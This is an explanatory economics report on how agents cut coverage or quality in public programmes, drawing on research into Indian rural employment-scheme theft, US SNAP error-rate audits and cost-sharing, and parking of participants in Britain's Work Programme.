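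An official could steal from this system by underpaying labourers or by reporting days they did not work. *The Marginal Rate of Corruption in Public Programs* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2013) gives the example of a labourer who works 10 days at a legal wage of 55 rupees a day. The official reports 20 days and pays the labourer 50 rupees for each day worked. The government reimburses 1,100 rupees, the labourer gets 500 and the official keeps 600. Of that 600, 50 rupees comes from underpaying the labourer, which is a quality cut, and 550 comes from the ten invented days.

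The invented days take nothing from the labourer, so he has little reason to object even if he finds out. Because the scheme had no fixed budget, money stolen this way came from taxpayers and did not reduce the amount available for workers. Invented days also make the programme appear to reach more people, or give them more work, than it does.

The records for this labourer would show 20 days at the correct wage. He could report the underpayment if he knew the legal wage, but he would not know what the official had written down. Niehaus and Sukhtankar therefore compared official records with labourers' own accounts. They sampled work recorded between March and June 2007 in three districts of the eastern state of Orissa, using the records that the law required the government to publish online. The sample contained 1,938 households, 439 of them in villages that conflict had made too dangerous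 to visit. Of the rest, the survey teams accounted for 1,408, either by interviewing the household or by confirming with three neighbours that it had moved away permanently, died out or never existed. Only 821 of the 1,408 said they had ever worked on the scheme, although the official records listed all of them as having worked.

In the middle of this period, on 1 May 2007, the state raised the legal daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees. The average wage in the official records rose, but the average wage that workers reported did not. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2012) estimates that the amount the government spent for every dollar that reached a worker rose from $4.08 to $5.03.

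Before the increase, an auditor who checked only the average wage would have found little wrong, because it was close to the legal 55 rupees. That average hid large differences, with some workers getting more than the legal wage and others less. It was also a poor guide to what would happen to additional money. Niehaus and Sukhtankar define marginal leakage as the share of each extra rupee of spending that fails to reach the worker:

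marginal leakage = 1 − (rise in wages received / rise in spending)

None of the extra spending reached workers, so marginal leakage was 100 per cent regardless of how much spending rose. Before the increase, overall leakage was about 75 per cent, and leakage through underpaid wages was close to zero.

The interviews took place many months after the work, so workers may have misremembered their wages. If they had confused the old wage with the new one, they should have reported between 55 and 70 rupees, but they didn't. Those who worked only after the increase, and so had no earlier wage to confuse it with, reported an average of 52. Some other shock might have held wages down in May. If so, wages should have risen more in villages where the records showed the new rate than in those where the records still showed the old one, but the survey found no sign of this.

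### Workers who knew and got nothing

Households that knew the legal wage had changed did 72 per cent of the work in the sample, and most of them knew the new figure. Their pay rose no more than other households' pay, so ignorance of the change doesn't explain the result.

If officials paid workers properly for fear of complaints, a higher legal wage should have meant higher pay. Niehaus and Sukhtankar set this out in a short formula. Let c be what it costs a worker to complain and π the chance that the complaint succeeds. To keep the worker quiet, the official must pay at least

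legal wage − c/π

If complaining costs a worker the equivalent of 3 rupees for each day worked and succeeds one time in five, an official can safely pay 15 rupees below the legal wage. The worker then receives 40 rupees when the legal wage is 55, and 55 when it is 70. So if the threat of complaints limits underpayment, every extra rupee in the legal wage should reach the worker. None did, and Niehaus and Sukhtankar conclude that this threat was not what limited underpayment.

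More than a third of the workers had had problems at work. When asked what they had done or would do about a problem, only 7 per cent said they would go to the higher officials responsible for hearing complaints. About three-quarters would go to village elders or the local officials who ran the scheme, and 22 per cent would do nothing, mostly because complaining took too much time and effort or they expected it to fail. A round trip to the nearest complaints office took three hours on average, but workers who lived closer did no better after the wage increase, so the journey can't have been the only obstacle.

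Niehaus and Sukhtankar argue that officials paid workers as much as they did, despite having so little to fear, because they needed people to turn up and workers could take private jobs instead. Although the legal wage was the same everywhere, the scheme paid more in villages with plenty of land and few labourers, where private employers would have had to pay more. An official could therefore ignore the new legal wage as long as he paid enough to compete with local farms.

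Fear of losing the job did seem to limit theft in another way. When the legal wage rose, officials could steal more for each workday they invented, so their posts became more valuable to them. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar find that theft fell on projects that paid by output, where rates hadn't changed, apparently because officials didn't want to risk their future takings. They estimate that total theft rose by 64 per cent less than it would have if the wage increase had been temporary, though they warn that the estimate is imprecise. An official who loses his post when caught thus also loses everything he expected to steal later. A crackdown on one kind of theft reduces that penalty, and may make other kinds more tempting.

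### Why information helped in Indonesia

Only the Indonesian study was randomized. The government chose at random which villages got cards, so the cards caused the difference. In Orissa, Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared workers who happened to know about the wage increase with workers who didn't, and these groups could differ in other ways. Better-informed workers probably also have more influence, though, which should have made knowledge look more useful than it was.

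No study has compared the two programmes directly, so the following explanations are inference. An Indonesian household could show the village head a central government document stating what it was entitled to. A labourer in Orissa had usually only heard about the new wage, which made it hard to prove what he was owed to whoever controlled the payment. Public knowledge may matter as well. The cards had a larger effect where the list was on display, and there is a faint sign of the same effect in Orissa, where some of the wage increase did reach workers in the 36 per cent of villages with an active non-governmental organisation. These organisations had formed a coalition to help people claim what the scheme owed them, but they may also have chosen villages that were already better run.

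Workers in Orissa and households in Indonesia also had different alternatives. The workers kept coming at the old wage because it matched what they could earn elsewhere, so an official lost nothing by ignoring what they knew. The Indonesian households had no other source of subsidised rice, and the village head had to reach some settlement with them in view of their neighbours. That may have left more room to argue about the rules.

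The difference is also easy to exaggerate, since Indonesian households were still losing more than half of their subsidy after the cards were distributed. Recipients in both countries were good at noticing a quality cut, but noticing it did not get them everything they were owed.

### People who asked for work and got none

An official in India can also save effort by turning applicants away, which cuts coverage. Under the 2005 law, applicants could claim unemployment compensation if officials did not find them work within 15 days. An official with no work to offer therefore has a reason not to record the application.

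The Orissa survey could not detect such refusals, because it drew its sample from the official records of people who had supposedly worked. The listed households that had never worked come closest to evidence of people left out, but some of them may never have wanted work, and others didn't exist. To count refusals, a survey has to sample from all rural households, as the Indonesian one did, and ask whether anyone sought work and failed to get it. Asking is necessary because India's guarantee covered every rural household, whereas Indonesia's survey had a list of who was probably entitled.

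A new law, known as VB-G RAM G, replaced the scheme's 2005 law on 1 July 2026 and guarantees 125 days of work a year, according to New India Samachar's *Now, A 125-Day Employment Guarantee In Rural India* (2026). Some of its provisions address the thefts in Orissa. People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* lists biometric checks on workers, satellite-style location tracking of projects, public disclosure of records, regular social audits and a formal complaints system. The biometric checks should make it harder to invent workdays, if officials can't get round them, but they do less to prevent underpayment and nothing for people who never got onto the site. The new complaints system will have to work much better than the one that existed on paper in Orissa.

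The new law also openly restricts when people can work. Namma KPSC's *VB—G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), a summary for people preparing for public-service exams, describes a mandatory 60-day pause during the farming season.

The changes in funding could produce refusals that are harder to see. The old scheme was supposed to fund as much work as people demanded, and the central government paid all the wages for unskilled labour. The new scheme ends that demand-driven funding and makes most states pay 40 per cent of the cost, which gives them a new reason to discourage applicants. Outlook India's *VB-G RAMG To Replace MGNREGA From July 1* reports that the head of a parliamentary panel has warned that some states may not take part fully. If a state's budget is also fixed, money spent on an invented workday can't pay for a real one. Workers would then have a reason they lacked in 2007 to care about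 false entries in the records. Those who were turned away would have the strongest reason, but they aren't in the records.

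## American food assistance, where benefit amounts are audited more strictly than refusals

Auditors of the main American food assistance programme check samples of both the people it served and the people it turned away. They check the amounts paid much more strictly than the refusals, and a 2025 law ties state budgets to the results of the payment check but not the refusal check. The programme is therefore close to a direct test of whether quality cuts stay hidden once someone measures them.

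The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, gave 42.4 million people $95.8 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Each household gets a monthly sum on a payment card, up to $994 for a family of four in fiscal 2026. The federal government, acting through the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), is the principal. It sets most of the rules and has so far paid for all the benefits. Its agents are the state agencies that decide who qualifies and how much each household gets.

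In SNAP, underpaying a household cuts service quality, while wrongly refusing it benefits cuts coverage. USDA considers most payment errors unintentional, but an audit that catches mistakes should also catch many deliberate underpayments.

### How the audit works

Every month, each state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. State reviewers interview these households again, check their circumstances against other sources and work out what they should have received. They spend more time on a case than the official who decided it. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that the reviews for fiscal 2023 covered 45,467 cases, about one in 490 of the 22.2 million households on the programme.

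USDA then reviews some of the same cases and can overrule the state. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the share it reviews at about half, while Bauer and Schanzenbach put it at about a third. Finally, USDA runs a regression on the state and federal findings to calculate each state's official error rate. The state must make up any underpayment a reviewer finds, and the household usually has to repay any overpayment.

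The federal check matters because each state, as the agent, reviews its own work first. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) shows that the federal review raised Nevada's reported error rate from 5.40 to 6.71 per cent and New Jersey's from 29.10 to 35.70 per cent. A few states' rates fell, but the national rate rose from 11.02 to 11.68 per cent. The federal check has not always been enough. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports* contain no national rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016, because reviews of the states' audit systems led the department not to report any.

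Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, which is only about 0.1 per cent of the benefits but roughly $2,200 per case reviewed. Weighing a sack of rice is much cheaper because every household is entitled to the same weight. A SNAP reviewer has to establish a household's income, rent and membership to work out the correct benefit before checking the payment against it.

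### The payment error rate

USDA measures a state's accuracy with a simple ratio:

payment error rate = total payment errors / total benefits paid

Overpayments and underpayments both count as positive amounts, so they don't cancel out. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that pays $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. The errors total $600,000, so its error rate is 6 per cent.

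The error rate is a share of what the state paid, not what it should have paid, so an underpayment raises it more than an overpayment of the same size. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth 2026) gives the example of a state with a single household, which should get $300. If the state pays it $400, the rate is 100/400, or 25 per cent. If the state pays it $200, the rate is 100/200, or 50 per cent. The difference is much smaller in a state with a million other households. If their error rate is 10 per cent, underpaying one more household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122.

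For fiscal 2026 the tolerance is $58 a month, so an eligible household's payment adds nothing to the error total if it is within $58 of the correct amount. A household entitled to $300 could receive $242, almost a fifth too little, and one entitled to $60 could receive $2, without adding to the error total. FRAC defends the tolerance because documenting small discrepancies takes staff time that agencies could use to address larger errors.

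A state could exploit the tolerance by underpaying every household by $58, but this would raise its error rate. Suppose a state correctly pays $300 each to 900 households and wrongly pays $300 each to another 100 that don't qualify. Its errors are $30,000 out of $300,000, or 10 per cent. If it then pays the 900 eligible households $242 each, the counted errors stay at $30,000, but total payments fall to $247,800 and the rate rises to 12.1 per cent. If it pays them $358 each, the rate falls to 8.5 per cent. Corinth points out that a state normally minimises its rate by overpaying by $58. Reviewers would also notice a widespread shortfall, because they must calculate the correct benefit to tell whether an error is small enough to ignore.

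*New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum 2026) reports that overpayments came to 9.28 per cent of benefits in fiscal 2025 and underpayments to 1.33 per cent. The counted underpayments were worth about $1.3 billion, which is a lot of money but, as a share of benefits, a very small shortfall compared with that of the Indonesian households who got a third of their rice subsidy. Cuts to the quality of SNAP's service are not well hidden when they exceed $58 a month.

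### Errors in refusals

States also sample households that they refused benefits or whose benefits they suspended or ended. USDA re-reviews some of these cases too, and publishes the share that contain an error as the *case and procedural error rate*. In fiscal 2024 the national rate was 43.81 per cent, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07 per cent in South Dakota to 82.30 per cent in Georgia.

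The rate doesn't measure the share of all eligible people who were treated wrongly, because the sample contains only people whom the state refused or removed. A second article by FRAC (2026) is therefore mistaken to conclude, from rates above 50 per cent in 14 states, that these states wrongly denied or ended benefits for more than half of eligible applicants and participants. An error also isn't always a wrongful refusal. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) explains that since fiscal 2012 reviewers have also checked whether the state acted on time and sent a proper notice. New Mexico Human Services Department's *SNAP Performance Report* adds that an unclear notice makes a case an error even if the refusal was correct.

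Suppose one state wrongly refuses 5 out of 100 sampled households and sends confusing letters to another 39 that don't qualify. A second state wrongly refuses 44, but its letters are all clear. Both have an error rate of 44 per cent. A principal that sees only this rate can't tell how many of the errors were confusing letters and how many were wrongful refusals of food aid.

The rate also leaves out some people who should have been served. FRAC says that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can record a proper refusal for failure to complete it. Super's claimant whose bus broke down would have much the same problem. People who give up before applying don't appear in the sample.

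A state can have a low error rate for payments and a high one for refusals. In fiscal 2024, Utah's payment error rate was 5.74 per cent, one of the lowest in the country, but its error rate for refusals was 67.15 per cent. Massachusetts had error rates of 14.10 per cent for payments and 21.08 per cent for refusals. Some of Utah's refusal errors may have been procedural, so its higher rate doesn't prove that it wrongly excluded more people, but USDA can learn very little about Utah's refusals from its payment record.

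States also face much heavier penalties for payment errors than for errors in refusals. A state whose error rate for refusals is above the national average must write a plan to improve it, but it pays no comparable fine. USDA gave bonuses for good performance, including on refusals, until Congress abolished them in 2018. The penalty for a coverage cut in the choice inequality is therefore close to zero, and better detection alone would do little to deter it.

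### The 2025 cost-sharing law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law signed on 4 July 2025, will make many states pay part of their residents' SNAP benefits for the first time. Each state's share will depend only on its payment error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

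The payments begin in October 2027, at the start of fiscal 2028. A state's share will normally depend on its error rate three years earlier, but for fiscal 2028 it can choose between its rates for fiscal 2025 and 2026. A state with an error rate of at least 13.33 per cent in fiscal 2025 does not have to pay until fiscal 2029, and a state with such a rate in fiscal 2026 does not have to pay until fiscal 2030. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) explains that the threshold comes from a provision that delays payment if the error rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20 per cent. Congress reportedly added the provision to win the support of the senators from Alaska, which had the highest error rate in the country.

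The exemption can make it expensive for a state to lower its error rate. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 6.86 per cent in fiscal 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it may now owe about $100 million for fiscal 2028, whereas it would owe nothing if its rate had stayed above 13.33 per cent. At the 2025 rates, 35 states would have to pay a total of about $9 billion in fiscal 2028.

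States already faced much smaller fines for payment errors. For fiscal 2023, USDA held Pennsylvania liable for $39.5 million on benefits of $3.7 billion. A 15 per cent share of the same benefits would be about $558 million. The older fines, which remain in force, also allow for sampling error. USDA imposes them only if, for two consecutive years, there is a 95 per cent probability that a state's true error rate is more than 5 per cent above the national rate.

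The cost-sharing rule makes no allowance for sampling error. The official rates for fiscal 2023 depended on federal reviews of 155 to 428 cases per state, and a typical state's rate had a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that the data can't reliably distinguish a state at 8.5 per cent from one at 7.1 per cent, although the first would pay twice as large a share. California's 2023 rate was close to the exemption threshold, and they calculate that sampling error alone gives it a 52 per cent chance of owing nothing and a 48 per cent chance of owing 15 per cent. Samples that are large enough to estimate the national rate well can therefore be too small to set an individual state's bill fairly.

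### When a state gains by enrolling someone

A common criticism of the payment error rate is that a state can improve it by turning eligible people away, since a wrongful refusal doesn't count as a payment error. Corinth shows that this is only partly right. The rate is an average of each household's error as a share of its benefit, with larger benefits weighing more. Enrolling another household therefore lowers the rate if

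expected error / benefit < state's current payment error rate

Suppose a state's error rate is 10 per cent. A pensioner with a fixed income is entitled to $200 a month, and the average counted error for such people is $8, or 4 per cent, so enrolling the pensioner lowers the state's rate. A waitress whose hours change every week is also entitled to $200, but the average counted error for people like her is $48, or 24 per cent, so enrolling her raises the rate.

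A state that wants a low error rate therefore has a reason to seek out people with simple circumstances and large benefits. Corinth cites earlier research that found needier people face greater obstacles to enrolment, so some of the poorest families outside the programme could be attractive to enrol. A state with a high error rate has more to gain from enrolling them. As the rate falls, fewer households have an expected error low enough to reduce it further. A household with an expected error of 8 per cent lowers a rate of 10 per cent but raises one of 6 per cent.

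The selection can save a state a great deal of money without making it more accurate. Suppose a state pays $700,000 to households with an average error of 4 per cent and $300,000 to households with an average error of 24 per cent. Its errors total $28,000 plus $72,000, a rate of 10 per cent, so under the permanent rules it is billed for 15 per cent of benefits, or $150,000. If new paperwork drives away half of the second group, errors fall to $64,000 on payments of $850,000. The rate is now 7.5 per cent, and the state's share falls to 5 per cent, or $42,500, though it makes as many mistakes as before on the households that remain. This is close to Ellis's model of dumping, in which providers avoid costly patients, except that here the cost comes from the risk of error.

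States will also have a more direct reason to reduce their caseloads. A state that pays 15 per cent of benefits saves $45 a month when it refuses a household entitled to $300, and the refusal doesn't add to its payment errors. If it enrols the household and underpays it by $100, it saves only $15, and the underpayment counts as an error. The federal government will still pay at least 85 per cent, so a state that values the aid its residents receive may not think saving $45 is worth the loss. But for a state that wants to save money, strict auditing of amounts makes cutting coverage more attractive than cutting quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of shift, in which agents neglect what the principal doesn't reward.

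Even an agency that wants to serve everyone may respond to strict audits of benefit amounts by asking applicants for more proof. FRAC says that in 2022 USDA began to count certain paperwork failures as payment errors even when the household had received the right amount. A reviewer could record an error if a landlord's form gave the rent, name and address but no telephone number. A caseworker can prevent such an error by refusing to approve anyone until the form is complete, but may then turn away an eligible family that can't get the landlord to fill it in again.

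### Nearly 10 per cent fewer households

Between June 2025 and April 2026, the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 per cent. The caseload was already falling modestly before the law passed, but the decline accelerated in October 2025, even though unemployment rose slightly over the ten months. Arizona's caseload fell by half, and only Alaska's rose. Bergh and Rosenbaum reported in late July 2026 that the number of people on SNAP had fallen by more than 4.5 million.

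Bergh and Rosenbaum work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that wants Congress to repeal the cost-sharing rule. They believe some states are driving out eligible people to lower their error rates, and Arizona is their main example. Arizona laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before the law passed and then demanded much more documentation. Until it changed the policy, it apparently refused people who couldn't document who lived in their home, even when it had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants who lived alone said officials told them to get a signed statement from someone who could confirm that they did. Others couldn't get through by phone for their interview, or waited months for a decision.

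Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew their claims twice as often. In Super's food-stamp example, this kind of change sharply cut a claimant's chances.

CBPP's account of Arizona gives a plausible mechanism, and the state openly aimed to bring its error rate below 6 per cent. Several of the wider claims are harder to assess. FRAC cites the high error rates for refusals, but those figures are for fiscal 2024, before the law existed. Arizona's rate that year was 28.85 per cent, well below the national average. The 2025 payment error rates don't help much either, because they mostly reflect how states ran the programme before the law, as APHSA (2026), an association of public human services agencies, notes.

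### Corinth's comparison of states

Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, tests whether states with more money at stake lost more recipients. The temporary exemption lets him compare states with different incentives. States with error rates between 6 and 13.33 per cent have the strongest reason to lower them, because a low rate in fiscal 2026 can reduce their bills for two years. Arizona could save about $0.6 billion if its benefits stayed at the 2025 level. States below 6 per cent have less to gain, and those above 13.33 per cent have a temporary reason not to improve, because they can delay paying by staying there.

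He groups the states by their fiscal 2024 rates, the latest that USDA had published during most of the ten months.

| Error rate in fiscal 2024 | Incentive to lower it in fiscal 2026 | States, counting Washington, D.C. | Average fall in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weak | 8 | 7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 33 | 10.3% (9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | None, or to keep it high | 10 | 7.2% |

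The states with the strongest incentive lost the most recipients on average, but the differences are small. Corinth tracks each group month by month and finds no statistically significant difference between them. His comparison allows for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. When he gives larger states more weight, the gap disappears, and if anything the states with the weakest incentive lost the most. The results are similar when he controls for unemployment, disaster aid and the share of recipients who were refugees or other noncitizens, and when he groups states by their 2025 rates instead.

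This is evidence against the claim that the size of a state's potential bill explains how far its caseload fell. The cost-sharing rule may still have had an effect, because Corinth compares states with one another and can't detect a response common to all of them. If every state tightened its procedures by the same amount because it expected to pay eventually, the three groups would look alike and his estimate would be zero. This is plausible because the permanent rule will apply to every state from fiscal 2030. In an APHSA survey he cites, 74 per cent of the 39 responding states had revised their interviews and added more probing questions.

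The groups also may not match what officials believed about their own states' error rates. States didn't officially learn their 2025 rates until June 2026, after the study period, and ten of the 51 jurisdictions fell into a different group than their 2024 rates suggested. Error rates aren't random, so states with high and low rates may also differ in other policies that affect caseloads. With only eight states in the comparison group, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

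He also measures outcomes by the total number of households, which doesn't distinguish an eligible family that gave up from an ineligible one that an official correctly removed. Under his formula, a state with a strong incentive might enrol more simple cases and fewer complicated ones, so its caseload could stay the same while eligible people lost their aid.

### Other reasons for the fall

The same law made several other changes to SNAP, some of which openly cut coverage.

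| Change | Who loses | Type of cut |
|---|---|---|
| Work requirement now covers adults up to 64 instead of 54, and parents of older children | People newly covered who neither meet the requirement nor qualify for an exemption | Announced coverage cut |
| Some refugees and asylum seekers no longer qualify | People in those groups | Announced coverage cut |
| Less generous treatment of utility and internet costs | Households whose benefit falls, and any that no longer qualify | Mainly an announced quality cut |
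| More paperwork and longer delays in some states | Eligible households that don't get through the process | Unannounced coverage cut |

None of these studies estimates how much of the decline came from each change. The work requirement applies nationally, so it can't easily explain on its own why Arizona's caseload fell by 50 per cent and California's by 5 per cent. But it may explain a large part of the fall elsewhere, especially since the law also made it harder for states to exempt areas with few jobs. Some states also misapplied the new rules. USDA didn't give states the information they needed to apply the work requirement until October 2025, three months after it took effect, and in June 2026 it confirmed in further guidance that some states had imposed the requirement on older people who should have been exempt. Such refusals are wrongful, but they come from confusion over the work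 rule, not from an attempt to lower the error rate.

Administration was also under strain. A 43-day federal shutdown in late 2025 disrupted November's benefits. From October 2026 the law cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 per cent, and some states may have begun cutting their spending early. An understaffed office can turn away eligible people without anyone intending it.

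CBPP's best evidence that the fall goes beyond the announced cuts is that it has affected many people the law didn't target. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate from data for 19 states that at least 1.5 million fewer children receive SNAP, though children don't have to meet the work requirement. Some of these children may have lost aid under the new immigration rules or because their parents earned more. The total decline has also exceeded the Congressional Budget Office's projections. The office expected states to respond to cost sharing by reducing or ending benefits for about 300,000 people in a typical month, but nobody has measured the actual number.

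To measure how many eligible people go without benefits, an auditor would have to sample people who left the program or never got in, establish their incomes and determine whether they qualified. Reviewers already do much of this for refused applicants, so USDA could probably learn something at little extra cost by reporting wrongful refusals separately from late or unclear notices. It would still need to investigate the cases of people refused for missing an interview, and to use a household survey to find those who never applied.

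The next payment error rates are due in June 2027. If Arizona's rate falls below 6 per cent, it won't be clear from the rate alone whether the state has become more accurate or has lost the families whose benefits were hardest to calculate.

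## Britain's Work Programme, where providers could not turn people away

The organisations that ran Britain's Work Programme had much less say over whom they served than American states have over food aid. A state that wants fewer difficult cases can demand more paperwork until some families give up. The Work Programme began in June 2011 and aimed to get long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the principal, decided who took part. Its job centres usually referred people after nine to twelve months out of work, and most had to attend or risk losing benefits.

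The agents were *prime providers*, which had up to two years to work with each person and could pass the work to subcontractors. Private companies won 35 of the 40 contracts (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014, *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*). DWP divided Great Britain into 18 areas, each with two or three prime providers, and randomly assigned each person to one of the providers in their area.

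DWP left the methods almost entirely to the providers, an arrangement known as a "black box". This gave the department less to administer. Carter (2018) notes in *Making Markets in Employment Support* that the department had 1,419 employment-support contracts with more than 580 contractors in 2008. Under the Work Programme, it had 40 contracts and few rules about the service to enforce.

DWP paid mainly for results. A provider earned about 10 per cent of the possible payment for a participant when the person joined, and another 25 per cent when the person had worked for three or six months. The other 65 per cent came in four-weekly payments for as long as the person stayed in work, up to a limit. The previous scheme had paid about 40 per cent when a person joined. DWP therefore knew who was on the programme and who had found lasting work, but knew little about what the provider had done for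 them.

To make harder cases worth a provider's effort, DWP sorted participants into nine payment groups, mostly by the benefit they claimed. The table shows five of them. Jobseeker's Allowance was the main unemployment benefit. Employment and Support Allowance, which was replacing the older Incapacity Benefit, was for people whose illness or disability limited their work.

| Payment group | Maximum fee per person, first year of the programme | Share of participants |
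|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 18 to 24 | £3,810 | 20% |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 25 or over | £4,395 | 45% |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, referred early | £6,600 | 25% |
| New claimants of Employment and Support Allowance | £6,500 | 6% |
| Employment and Support Allowance, formerly on Incapacity Benefit | £13,720 | 1% |

### Creaming and parking

In employment services, *creaming* means concentrating effort on the people most likely to earn the provider a fee, and *parking* means giving the rest minimal attention. Parking is close to what Ellis calls *skimping* in health care. Carter distinguishes both from *cherry-picking*, in which a provider recruits only the easier cases among those who qualify.

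Cherry-picking cuts coverage because it keeps people out. Creaming and parking happen after people have joined, so they change the quality of service each person gets. A parked participant may get only an occasional phone call but still counts as served.

A provider deciding whether to spend another £500 on someone can compare the cost with the extra fees it expects:

expected gain = rise in the chance of a lasting job × fee − cost of the help

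The real first-year maximum for a jobseeker aged 25 or over was £3,995, made up of £1,200 for the job and 13 further payments of £215. This excludes the £400 joining fee, which the provider kept whether or not the jobseeker found work. The illustration uses invented chances and assumes that anyone who gets a job keeps it long enough to earn the provider every payment.

| | Person closer to work | Person further from work |
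|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lasting job without the extra help | 40% | 5% |
| Chance with the extra help | 60% | 10% |
| Extra fees the provider expects | £799 | £200 |
| Expected gain after spending £500 | £299 | −£300 |

The help doubles the second person's chances, but the provider loses money by giving it. The provider breaks even only if spending £500 raises someone's chances by about 12.5 percentage points. For the same reason, it may neglect people who hardly need help. If help would raise someone's chances from 80 to 85 per cent, the provider does better to save the £500, because it will probably collect the fee anyway. High job rates among the easiest cases are therefore weak evidence that the provider helped them.

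A higher fee can make it worth helping a harder case. For a former Incapacity Benefit claimant, the most a provider could earn after the joining fee was £13,120. Raising the chance of earning it by five percentage points was worth £656, so the provider would gain £156 by spending the £500. But higher fees work this way only if the payment groups separate easy cases from hard ones. The two people in the table could both be jobseekers over 25, in which case the fee would be the same for both.

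### What providers said they did

Rees and colleagues interviewed staff at four primes and 14 subcontractors in two areas of England, and eight other industry informants. One subcontractor said, "People are not using the word parking because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening." According to the subcontractor, staff openly rated participants red, amber or green on their first day. Staff saw green participants once or twice a week and amber ones at least once a fortnight, while a red participant might get a phone call once a month.

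Another provider disagreed, saying that some people looked parked because they needed other help, such as treatment for a drug problem, before job support could do any good. Some parking also seemed accidental. Advisers with heavy caseloads didn't always know which specialist could help someone, so they kept the person on their own list and made little progress.

The official evaluation found a similar pattern. For *Work Programme evaluation*, Newton, Meager and colleagues observed the programme and interviewed participants, job-centre staff and provider staff up to June 2012. Newton's *The Work Programme* reports that providers routinely sorted people by how ready they seemed for work, and that advisers had less frequent contact with those they judged hardest to help. These participants also had little chance of being referred to a specialist. Newton found it hard to avoid concluding that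 creaming and parking were taking place, but warned that "less does not mean worse", because some harder-to-help people had longer and more thorough meetings.

Interviews are the most direct evidence of parking because they describe the service itself. But these studies covered few providers, and an admission by one of them can't show how common the practice was. A later stage of the evaluation, summarised in Meager, Newton and Sainsbury's *Work Programme evaluation*, added a large two-wave survey of participants. A survey like this can establish how often people saw their advisers without relying on the provider's word. Deciding whether a monthly meeting was too little would still require a judgement about each person's needs.

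### What the job figures showed

DWP expected its fees to narrow the employment gap between disadvantaged participants and everyone else. Rees and colleagues examined the first 27 months of results, by the end of which just under 15 per cent of referrals had led to a job outcome payment. Disabled participants did worse than others in all 40 contracts. Young lone parents did worse than other young people in most contracts, while older lone parents tended to do slightly better than other older participants.

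Carter later obtained DWP's records on 1,563,874 people who joined between June 2011 and June 2014, all of whom had received the full two years of support. Of these, 32.6 per cent had achieved a job outcome. Jobseekers aged 18 to 24 had the highest rate, 37 percentage points above the lowest, which was for former Incapacity Benefit claimants, the group for whom DWP offered the highest fee. The gaps between groups widened over the period.

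Participants who reported a disability had about half the job outcome rate of those who didn't. Carter then used a regression to compare people who were alike in other recorded respects, including benefit history, medical diagnosis, work record and local unemployment. Reporting a disability still multiplied the odds of a job outcome by 0.76, which would reduce a 33 per cent chance to about 27 per cent. Being over 60 instead of under 25 cut the odds to about a fifth, which would reduce a 33 per cent chance to about 9 per cent.

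Carter reasons that if the fees had worked, none of these characteristics would still affect a person's chances. The fees clearly failed that test. But the test measures whether results are equal, so a provider could fail it even while working harder for its disabled participants than for anyone else.

### Harder cases or less help?

The main objection to inferring neglect from these gaps is that some people are harder to place however much help they get. Suppose that with proper help 40 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another would find lasting work, and that parking cuts the second figure to 10 per cent. DWP then sees a gap of 30 percentage points, only five of which are due to neglect. Unless it knows the 15 per cent figure, it cannot detect that loss.

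Rees and colleagues accept that their figures don't prove parking, but argue that providers' practices are more likely to have been involved because the gaps are consistent across the contracts. This consistency is weak evidence, though, because disabled people would also do worse in every contract if employers everywhere were reluctant to hire them.

Carter answers the objection better by comparing the Work Programme with Work Choice, a smaller, voluntary scheme for disabled people. DWP specified more of the service in Work Choice and tied less of the payment to results. Many people with similar health problems could have ended up in either programme. Carter used records of health, benefits, employment and family circumstances to match nearly 24,000 people who joined Work Choice between April 2013 and September 2014 with similar Work Programme participants.

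| Over 15 months | Work Choice | Matched Work Programme participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | £2,846 | £1,559 |
| Average time in work | 3.7 months | 2.5 months |
| People with any recorded earnings | 41% | 33% |

Matching increased the difference in average earnings from £337 to £1,288, because the unmatched Work Programme average included many healthier people. The recorded difficulty of the cases therefore can't explain why disabled people did so much worse on the Work Programme.

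Unrecorded differences might explain some of the gap, since people who volunteer for a scheme may be keener to work than those who have to attend. The matching was also imperfect. In the two years before joining, the matched Work Programme participants had spent an average of 300 days on Jobseeker's Allowance, compared with 260 for the Work Choice participants. Carter considers the remaining differences too small to undermine the result, but she can't say which feature of Work Choice produced it. If Work Choice spent more on each person, part of the gap would reflect that spending rather than neglect by Work Programme providers.

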